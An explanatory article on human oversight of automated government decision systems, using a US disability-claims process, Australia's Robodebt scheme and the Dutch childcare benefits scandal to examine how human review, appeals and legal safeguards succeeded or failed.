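# Human oversight of automated government decisions and the protection of the people they affect

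## What it means for a person to oversee a government decision

Human oversight of automated government decisions consists of the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop software that makes or shapes an official decision about someone. The software ranges from fixed formulas for calculating a payment rate to models that learn patterns from past cases. It helps decide who receives a benefit, who owes a debt, whom an agency investigates and how much care an older person gets. In October 2025, Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions. Its *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies* lists social services, taxation, aged care and veterans' entitlements among the areas of use.

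Governments that use such software usually promise that a person will oversee it. How effective that oversight is depends on where in the process the person is involved and what they can see and change at that point.

### One claim, from application to appeal

A warehouse worker in the United States who injures their spine and applies for disability benefits must show that they cannot do "substantial gainful activity" because of a condition that has lasted, or is expected to last, at least twelve months, or that will probably end in death. Workshop slides from the National Academies (April 2026) describe the process. A local field office of the Social Security Administration, the federal agency in charge, checks the non-medical requirements. Examiners at a state office then gather the medical evidence and decide. A worker who is denied can ask the state office to reconsider, and after that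 can appeal to a federal administrative law judge.

Early in the process, a predictive model screens new applications for those where approval is highly likely and medical evidence is readily available, and the agency handles those first. The Social Security Administration (2024) explains in its inventory of AI uses that the model's scores are based on the application forms of millions of earlier applicants. The model isn't used to deny claims, but if our worker has seen few doctors, the claim probably stays in the ordinary queue.

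The examiner then needs medical records. An agency official quoted in Robles's *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (2026) said electronic exchange can now deliver them within seconds or minutes. But a task force of disability and technology specialists found that one person's file can exceed 1,000 pages, about 80% of it unstructured (National Academy of Social Insurance, *Phase One Report*, 2025). At ten seconds a page, reading 1,000 pages takes nearly three hours. Some state examiners therefore use IMAGEN, a program that organises the file and brings key medical evidence forward, for both the initial decision and the reconsideration.

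If the worker appeals to a judge, other software sorts the cases into groups so that staff can specialise, and a program named Insight checks the judge's draft for weaknesses and inconsistencies. The Appeals Council, which can review the judge's ruling, also uses Insight.

People make every formal decision on this claim, but software affects how soon the worker gets an answer, which pages the examiner reads first and which draft rulings get a second look. Without the software, the result could still depend heavily on which judge heard the claim. For many years, some judges granted about 10% of the claims before them and others about 90%.

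### What the software does, and where its errors show

*Automated Decision Making* (2025), by Australia's federal complaints body, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, defines an automated system as one that automates part or all of an administrative decision-making process. The system may make the decision itself, for instance by applying a statutory formula to someone's income. It may also recommend a decision to an official, summarise a file, or gather facts by matching data from different sources. The American screening model ranks cases, which is a different function from any of these.

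These uses differ most in where a mistake becomes visible. When a system makes the decision, the mistake appears in the letter sent to the claimant, who can dispute it. When a system only recommends a decision, an official has a chance to catch the mistake first. A bad ranking shows up only as a longer wait, which looks like any other wait. A bad summary may be the hardest to notice, because an examiner who never sees the surgeon's note on page 640 will reason carefully and in good faith but still reach the wrong decision.

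Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say that AI will not replace the people who process veterans' claims, but Representative Nikki Budzinski says that some of the department's employees report getting incorrect information from the AI tools (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Both statements can be true, because a processor who keeps the job can still work from bad information.

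The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, draws on cases like these in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) to argue that when officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their agency should oversee the system as if it operated on its own. That seems the right default, since an agency that calls its software "only advisory" has a motive to check it less.

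### In, on and over the loop

Officials often describe an overseer's position in relation to a "loop". The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Key terms* defines a human *in the loop* as someone who reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision, and a human *on the loop* as someone who supervises a system that runs by itself and intervenes when needed. A person *over the loop*, a less settled term, sets the rules in advance and reviews the aggregate results afterwards.

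Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role rather than their position. No decision is made without the person in the loop, whereas the person on the loop can redirect decisions that are made by default. Suppose a system proposes to cut someone's benefit while the responsible officer is off sick. If the officer has to approve the cut, the benefit stays the same. If the cut takes effect after 48 hours unless the officer vetoes it, the claimant loses money. The type of oversight therefore determines who bears the loss when an official is absent or inattentive.

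Requiring a person to sign off on a decision does not ensure that they think about it, but Baum and Laux's definition still counts that person as in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. This is why Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, distrust the phrase "human in the loop" and compare it to greenwashing. They want readers to ask what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence there is of that effect.

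Someone over the loop, such as a manager who notices that refusals have doubled in one county, can correct the system for future claimants, but the people it has already refused need a separate remedy. The EDPS similarly notes that when reviewers check only a sample of decisions, errors in the other files may remain. Yet an examiner who handles one claim at a time cannot notice that refusals have doubled. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accordingly argue for at least three layers of oversight, covering single outputs before they do harm, the system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance with law and contracts.

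### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful account of what makes an overseer effective, drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. It treats reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and proposes that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and how to avert it. Our examiner needs the original records and some idea of what IMAGEN tends to miss, but does not need to understand its mathematics. *Self-control* is the ability to choose a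 course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or hours of dull monitoring can destroy. *Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the decision affects.

On this account, power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and oversight is effective when the person overseeing is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. It follows that an agency that withholds power or information from its officials cannot fairly blame them for the harm they failed to stop.

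Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes the four conditions more likely to hold, rather than as a condition itself, and time pressure as something that undermines them. Both deserve separate attention in a benefits office. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in the subject 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. These were short workshops on student tests, so they only suggest what might happen to an official with a quota. American disability examiners now clear 13% more cases a week, according to the Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026). It is unclear from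 this figure alone whether better tools saved them time or they read less of each file.

An overseer also needs a reason to act. Having to answer for one's decisions may help, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it can backfire. An official who must file a report after every override (a replacement of the system's result with a different one) may stop overriding. Poland's employment service had several of these problems at once. Between 2014 and 2019, the EDPS recounts, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the system presented its results in ways that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

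Two of the four conditions, "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, are deliberately vague, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough for a given job. An overseer might also seem to meet all four conditions and still miss errors, because people tend to accept a system's output without enough checking (automation bias). Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. An agency probably needs both tests, using the conditions to design the job and the results to find out whether the design worked. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price want policymakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines rather than simply add a person to it.

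### Why government is a special case

Unlike a private firm, which can mostly adopt a scoring tool if it wants to, an official has only the powers that the law confers. Australia's federal legislative drafters therefore insist that a system that itself makes decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) adds that the law must name a person, by title, with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or head of department. The law treats the system's decision as theirs, but they will almost certainly never see the individual claim, so the person who is legally responsible may not be the one who actually oversees the decision. Separate tests determine whether an official's involvement counts in law.

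People also cannot go to a different agency. Our warehouse worker can apply only to the Social Security Administration, whose benefits are often a household's only or main income. A firm that treats customers badly may notice them leaving, but an agency has to rely on complaints and appeals to learn of its mistakes.

Discretion is the choice the law leaves to an official to decide how much weight each circumstance of a case deserves. According to the Ombudsman's guide, a statute usually gives discretion when it says that an official "may" do something, or sets a test such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person". An official who applies fixed criteria inflexibly instead of weighing the circumstances *fetters* the discretion, and the decision may be invalid. Software that applies the same criteria to everyone can repeat this error in thousands of cases. Australian courts have not yet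 settled whether a person must exercise every discretion personally, and the Ombudsman advises agencies not to automate discretions until they have independent legal advice.

The same reasoning seems to apply to an official who accepts every recommendation unread, because nobody has weighed the case. Software need not have this effect, and the Ombudsman describes designs that help, such as systems that set out the relevant factors and require the official to record reasons.

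### Rights, wellbeing and interests

Official promises to put people first, including Australia's, tend to treat rights, wellbeing and interests as one thing, though a decision can serve one without serving the others. A *right* is a claim that others have a duty to respect and that its holder can invoke, such as a right to a hearing. *Wellbeing* is how well someone's life goes, including their health, income and security. An *interest* is any stake a person has in what happens, whether or not the law protects it or the person notices it. Examples include keeping one's medical history private and having a benefits office nearby. Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which the Ombudsman's guide summarises, also list wellbeing separately from respect for human rights, and they mention communities and groups as well as individuals.

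A slow decision can harm the worker's wellbeing and their interest in a prompt answer even when the records are accurate, each official follows the law, and the examiner approves the benefit. In August 2024 an initial decision took 231 days, up from 110 in 2017, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance. In that time, a person who cannot work may use up their savings and fall behind on the rent. If the law sets no deadline, the delay breaches no right, and the worker has nothing to appeal because the claim was approved.

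The Social Security Administration reports that initial disability decisions now arrive 40 days faster than in January 2025, and that pending claims fell from 1.27 million to 830,000 in 20 months (Washington Examiner, *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*, 2026). This complicates the case for oversight, because a second human check on every file would protect some claimants from error but make all of them wait longer.

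A community can be harmed even when no member has a complaint. The screening model favours claims with readily available evidence, and the National Academy of Social Insurance notes that some applicants have little evidence because they lack insurance, have been homeless or live where medical facilities are few. Suppose claims from one rural county took a month longer than average for this reason. Every claimant would eventually get a correct decision, and none could show that their claim should have been decided before somebody else's. But they would still have gone an extra month without income, and the county's shops and landlords would have been affected too. Someone would have to compare waiting times by county to find the pattern, because no appeal would reveal it.

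### Assurance

Such comparisons belong to *assurance*, the process of gathering evidence that a system meets stated requirements and deciding whether an agency may start or continue using it. Assurance includes checking whether oversight, which acts on decisions and on the running system, works. The Ombudsman's guide tells agencies to map where a decision involves discretion, test the rules in the software, train staff, provide avenues of review, prepare to find and repair errors, and monitor the system for as long as it runs.

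For the worker's claim, useful evidence would include how often examiners rely on records that IMAGEN did not bring forward, how long they spend on a file, and how many refusals judges later reverse. An agency can collect most of this itself, but it is then assessing its own work. Outside bodies provide another kind of assurance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission* describes the office's purpose as providing assurance that agencies act with integrity and treat people fairly, partly by considering complaints. But only people who suspect that something went wrong complain, and claimants may never have reason to suspect that the summary left out a page of their file or that their county is at the back of the queue.

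## Robodebt and the removal of human checks

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian government scheme that used automated comparisons of income records to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits through Centrelink, ran pilots in 2015, moved the process online in September 2016 and stopped raising debts based solely on these comparisons in November 2019. Such debts had no legal basis. A Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

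The software was simple. It did not learn from past cases or predict anything, and its central step was a division.

### From a yearly total to a fortnightly debt

Recipients reported their income every fortnight because the law based each fortnight's benefit on what they actually earned in that fortnight. Employers reported to the tax office for a longer period, often the whole financial year. The overview of the Commission's report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the department combined the two records.

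The software compared the employer's figure with the income the person had declared. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, gave details that failed to explain the gap, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period under review. Wherever the averaged amount exceeded what the person could earn before their benefit fell, the department assumed it had overpaid them and raised a debt.

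Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then receives benefits for 13 fortnights with no income. They correctly report zero each time and owe nothing. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and counts A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (an invented rule, to keep the sums simple), the software would find an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. The department also charged a 10% penalty, which would raise the demand to A$5,720.

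The yearly total in this example is correct, but it doesn't show when the person earned the money. Averaging gives the right fortnightly figures only when someone earns the same amount every fortnight. If the employer had recorded the exact dates of the job, the software could have divided the total by 13 and found no overpayment. But employers only had to state the financial year, and exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose shifts varied. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, noted on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student who graduates in December and starts work in January earns little in the first half of the Australian tax year and a full wage in the second.

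### The checks that staff used to make

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared tax and benefit records and treated a discrepancy as a reason to open a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy. In our example, one phone call would probably have settled the matter. If the recipient had no ready explanation, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay information. The department might raise a debt only after these checks. Staff did sometimes average income, but in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the result matched their actual earnings.

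Robodebt removed these steps from most cases. The department planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and the savings depended on keeping its own staff out of the process. Its letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker alleged that officers could not check the automated results against evidence people had already provided, according to extracts from the Commission's report published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

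The burden of proof shifted to recipients at the same time. Officers had previously used their legal powers to find out whether a debt existed. Now recipients had to show that it didn't, sometimes by accounting for income they had earned five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some recipients couldn't get records because their employers had closed, and some did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

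Many people never learned that they had anything to disprove, because the department wrote to old postal addresses and to online accounts that former recipients might have stopped checking. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to average the income of most of the rest. Some people who did reply confirmed the employer's figure because it was their correct income for the year, and nobody warned them that the department would then average it. The Commission found that by 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online process.

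The department collected the money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds and using debt collectors. To charge the penalty lawfully, it also needed strong evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, and an average is not evidence of that.

### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

Officials had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, wrote that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might be inconsistent with it. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said no new legislation was needed. It also did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would stay the same.

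Once the online system was sending 20,000 notices a week, newspapers published many accounts of wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in early 2017. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new in-house opinion that averaging was permissible as a last resort, but the opinion cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman decided not to question the legality of averaging in the April 2017 report, which found that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then answered critics by citing the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

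In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a former deputy secretary of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that a former Human Services manager had misled Social Services staff over the 2015 proposal, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). External assurance depends on the evidence an agency provides, and in this case it helped shield the scheme from scrutiny for two more years.

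People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace a benefit decision with its own. In some cases its members set debts aside because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. Human Services corrected the debt of the person who had appealed but went on averaging everyone else's income. The first level of the tribunal did not publish its rulings, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

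In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar and former tribunal member Carney (2026) writes that the government did not appeal any of these rulings. An appeal would have led to a public ruling at a higher level, with consequences for the whole scheme, and Carney reports the Commission's finding that officials deliberately avoided one. The right of appeal therefore helped people who had the confidence to use it and could understand a notice that did not explain the calculation.

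In August 2018 a draft opinion from the law firm Clayton Utz also concluded that averaging was impermissible. Officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. In 2019 two recipients sued the government in the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, Human Services recalculated the debt as zero using other evidence, and so avoided a ruling on averaging. Government lawyers suggested asking the Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the exact period. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, that November. As part of the settlement, the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

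### The debts and the settlements

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures come from Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The Commission's totals from three years earlier were slightly lower. Carney gives a higher count of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. Part of the gap may be debts that staff calculated from information recipients had supplied. The court did not count these as unlawful averaging, although Carney describes all 794,000 debts as legally unfounded.

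Recipients began a class action in November 2019. In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging, and in June 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million on top of the refunds. The Royal Commission later released thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to challenge the settlement, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Such conduct would amount to *misfeasance in public office*, a civil wrong that depends on an official's state of mind and is hard to prove.

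The government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million in costs. Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The misfeasance claim never went to trial, though Beach thought it was stronger for the period after 2017, when the problems were plain. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. Nearly three-quarters of that is refunded or cancelled debts that the government had no right to claim.

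People from whom the department took money can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, and some others can receive A$1,000 if they show they suffered a loss. People can also make larger individual claims, with up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric injury. The judge accepted that many documented deaths were connected with the debts, and the settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after losing someone close to them in this way. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individual payments should begin in mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the online system went live.

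### Would a human reviewer have been enough?

In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The old process gives this reading some support, because officers who telephoned recipients and obtained pay records would have found that many of the supposed debts did not exist.

But the department also ran the scheme with staff handling cases, and this did not fix a method that gave them the wrong evidence. Services Australia, as the agency is now called, lists a "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" among the scheme's early versions. (PAYG data are the income figures that employers send to the tax office.) In 2015 staff processed cases by hand but still relied on the tax figure when a recipient didn't respond. The pilot results implied that about 60% of the planned reviews would end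 in a debt that was probably inaccurate, according to extracts published by Self Employed Australia.

The *Amato* declaration supports the same conclusion, since it concerns what could satisfy a decision-maker, human or otherwise. If an officer had approved the A$5,200 debt in our example using only the yearly total, that decision would have been just as unlawful as the software's. Earlier officers could protect people because they had the power to obtain payslips and used it before raising a debt, so they were replacing the average with better evidence more than reviewing it.

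Investigating every case this way would have made the business plan unworkable, because the department went from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 notices a week. It hired large numbers of temporary staff anyway, to answer enquiries when the online system failed. Human investigation would probably have prevented most of the false debts, but at that scale the department could afford only human approval, which would have prevented few of them.

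Parliament could have made averaging lawful, and a conscientious reviewer would then have had to apply it. Carney imagines a scheme identical to Robodebt except that it is legal, and doubts that Australia's safeguards at the time would have ended it without a change of government. The case is hypothetical, but the history of the real scheme supports Carney's judgement. Press coverage, tribunal rulings and the Ombudsman had all failed to end Robodebt before the court cases did.

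### The Commission's recommendations and the missing law

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically on automated decisions, neither of which requires a human reviewer. First, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. People affected should have a clear path to review, departments should explain in plain language on their websites that they automate decisions and how, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Second, the government should consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit the technical aspects of automated decisions, as well as their fairness, bias and ease of use.

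Other recommendations address the ways warnings had failed: proposals taken to Cabinet should include legal advice on whether they need legislation, the tribunal should publish significant first-level rulings on social security, and agencies should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It has carried out many of them. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024 with power to publish significant rulings and a duty to report systemic problems, and a 2025 law requires agencies to assist the Ombudsman. Carney sees real progress for individuals, but notes that the tribunal had finalised 4,358 social security cases by June 2025 and published only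 104 social security decisions by the end of July. Not every ruling deserves publication, but second-level social security hearings are no longer open to the public, so a flaw in a mass system now becomes public only if tribunal members recognise it and choose to publish their decision.

The law on automation has moved much more slowly. In November 2023, iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had promised money to develop a framework but had committed only to "considering" the audit body. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and published a summary that August. Carney criticises its consultation paper for neglecting monitoring and enforcement, and says that the government did not return to the subject until July 2026. It then assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, according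 to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The same article reports that agencies disclose little without one. Only four of the 23 agencies in the information regulator's review said that they used automated decisions, and they did not say clearly how.

Parliament has meanwhile widened the use of automation. A bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", a category that includes exercises of discretion. iTnews reported an objection from the former human rights commissioner Ed Santow that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the bill passed in August 2026 amid a dispute over automation.

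Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament who compares Robodebt with aged-care tools that people can hardly override, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would prohibit unlawful automation, generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, and require them to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected. The prohibition would have added little in Robodebt's case, since income averaging was already unlawful. An explanation of each calculation might have helped more, because recipients could have seen that the department had spread their wages over months when they had no job.

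The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). OPAX records no stage for the bill after the day it was introduced. In late 2026, more than three years after the Commission reported, Australia still had no general law on automated decisions by federal agencies.

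## Dutch childcare benefits and reviewers who were given no reasons

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. Unlike Robodebt, which took officials out of most cases, the Dutch system had a person decide every application that the software picked out for checking. These officials were given no explanation of why the software had picked an application.

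The benefit, introduced in 2005, covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Parents on low incomes can get back up to 96% of the cost, and those on high incomes 33.3%. The tax authority's benefits division (now a separate agency) pays in advance and settles the account after the year ends, so a parent can owe money without having done anything wrong. About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published its report on the benefits division, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, in July 2020.

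### How the model chose applications

From April 2013 to November 2019, the agency ran a "risk classification model" every month, just before it paid out childcare and rent benefits. The Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains how it worked. Staff gave the software thousands of applications that colleagues had already judged correct or incorrect, along with several dozen indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and daycare. The software measured how strongly each indicator was associated with errors and weighted it accordingly. If incorrect applications often involved a daycare centre more than 10 kilometres from home, a parent who lived 15 kilometres away got a higher risk score.

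Each new application or change received a score between 0 and 1, which estimated the risk that the application contained a mistake. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. In principle, officials reviewed everything above 0.8, plus the next highest scores as far as staffing allowed. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the agency had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

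One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Dual nationals counted as Dutch, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The ministry gives two reasons for including the indicator. A criminal group had recently brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands and claimed benefits in their names, and staff had found that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the application and made more mistakes. The second reason seems a better argument for helping these applicants with the form than for treating them as a risk.

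Nationality alone could not get an application selected, but the model also used another indicator of foreign origin. It measured how long the applicant had held a citizen service number, to estimate how long they had lived in the country. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a later letter to parliament, acknowledged that this indicator was also linked to nationality. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the about 79,000 people selected by the model whom officials reviewed between 2014 and 2019.

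The nationality indicator lost predictive value as staff added more correct applications from non-Dutch parents, and the agency dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018. The data protection authority found its use unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister in December 2021. In July 2017 the tax authority had told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select these applicants for extra checks, but the benefits director conceded in April 2019 that the tax authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete.

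### What the reviewers knew

According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the official handling an application could not see which indicators had produced its score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) builds on this finding and calls the model a "black box". The Ministerie van Financiën says that reviewers did not know the score either, only that the application had reached them.

Hiding a score might help a reviewer judge a file afresh, but only if the reviewer starts from a neutral position. A reviewer who sees 0.93 may keep looking until something turns up. However, an official on a supervision team who receives a file without explanation also has reason to suspect that something is wrong with it, and does not know what to look for.

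The scores did not always stay hidden. In 2022 the ministry told parliament that the agency had also given them to a team that screened reports of abuse. That team could pass the scores on to fraud teams and to officials doing manual reviews. Some officials may therefore have had a score but no reasons for it, which is arguably worse than having neither. Four months before telling parliament this, the ministry had said that the agency's investigations into organised fraud did not use the model.

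### Why the review did not protect families

Reviewers compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong. The benefits agency's own study of its files, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), is the best evidence of what happened next. Its sample included 100 childcare applications selected by the model in which the agency ended up stopping the benefit. Officials had sent 92 of these parents a request for information, and 88 of them did not reply or replied incompletely. The law required the agency to send a reminder and set a further deadline before stopping the benefit, but only six of the 88 got a reminder. Officials telephoned the parent or someone else, such as the daycare provider, in 15 of the 100 cases.

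The study did not examine whether each decision was right. But judging by the figures, most of these benefits seem to have stopped because paperwork was missing, not because an official had found the parent ineligible. As in Robodebt, failing to respond counted against the recipient. Thirty of the 100 parents later objected or asked for a revision, and 21 succeeded. The ministry also admits that the agency sometimes lost documents or failed to record them properly, and then wrongly cut the benefit.

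Accounts differ on how much parents were told. Amnesty says that parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. The agency's study found that nearly all the letters in its sample clearly stated what information the parent should send. Both may be true, since a letter can list the required documents without explaining what the agency doubts. A reviewer who didn't know that distance had raised the score would not know to ask why the daycare was 15 kilometres away, and so would not learn that it was next to the parent's office.

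Officials also had reasons to presume fraud. The agency had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, and Amnesty argues that this rewarded it for recovering money whether or not the accusation was correct. Reviewers could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however small.

Until the end of 2019, the agency also applied the law so strictly that a family could lose its entire benefit over a small error, such as a missing signature on the childcare contract or a shortfall in the parent's own contribution. Suppose childcare costs €12,500 a year, the benefit covers 96% of it (€12,000), and the parent pays €400 of the remaining €500. Under a proportional rule, the parent would keep 96% of the €12,400 actually paid and repay €96, but under the agency's all-or-nothing approach, the parent had to repay the full €12,000.

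Amnesty reports that when parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the agency by default also recorded "intent or gross negligence", without checking for either. This barred the parents from repaying in instalments. Poorer families had more to repay because they had received larger benefits.

Better information for the reviewer would not have solved this part of the problem. If the parent really had paid €100 too little, a reviewer who fully understood the score could still have reclaimed the full €12,000.

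### How much of the harm came from the model

The model affected a family's chance of a check, while the law and the agency's practice determined how much the family could lose from one. The average loss is the chance of a check multiplied by the loss that follows. If the model raises a group's chance of review from 1% to 2%, and every family in the group has made the €100 mistake above, the average loss per family rises from €120 to €240 under the all-or-nothing approach. Under a proportional rule, it rises from about €1 to about €2. The discrimination is the same in both cases, and wrong in both, but people are bankrupted only under the all-or-nothing approach.

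The agency used the model for both childcare and rent benefits, so its records allow a rough test. Officials cut or stopped 60% to 70% of the selected applications for each benefit. They recorded intent or gross negligence in 3,085 of about 26,000 selected childcare cases (12%) but in only 612 of about 67,000 rent cases (0.9%). The study suggests that the rule tying this label to the size of the debt may explain the difference. If so, being selected by the model was far more dangerous for parents than for tenants because of what the agency did afterwards.

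The study also compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 that the agency had checked because the benefit was large. It found no sign that officials treated the first group more harshly, though they telephoned somewhat more often in those cases. Excluding files chosen because the parent was a recognised victim, the share of people later recognised as victims of the scandal was almost identical in the two groups (146 of 500 against 145 of 500).

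This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers picked equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits for both groups, so their sample cannot show whether selection by the model led to more cuts. Even among parents whose benefit went up after the review, 32 of 100 were later recognised as victims, presumably because of something else the agency had done. The comparison group also went through the same strict system, so both groups could have been treated equally badly.

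Still, the model's monthly selection does not seem to have picked out most recognised victims. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected for either benefit, about 5,500 were recognised as victims, while 19,000 parents had received compensation by June 2021. The agency did not use the model when it settled accounts after the end of the year, and it ran separate investigations into suspected organised fraud, in which officials themselves searched by nationality. According to Amnesty, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led the agency to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

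Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. That seems right, since strict enforcement probably accounts for most of the debt but does not explain why people with low incomes or foreign passports faced so many of the checks.

### Compensation

The government promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each. By mid-2021, 42,000 people had come forward as victims, though nobody knew the exact number affected, and about 70,000 children also qualified for payments. The flat payment also led to errors. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which slowed help for the real victims.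 The ministry is not asking for the money back.

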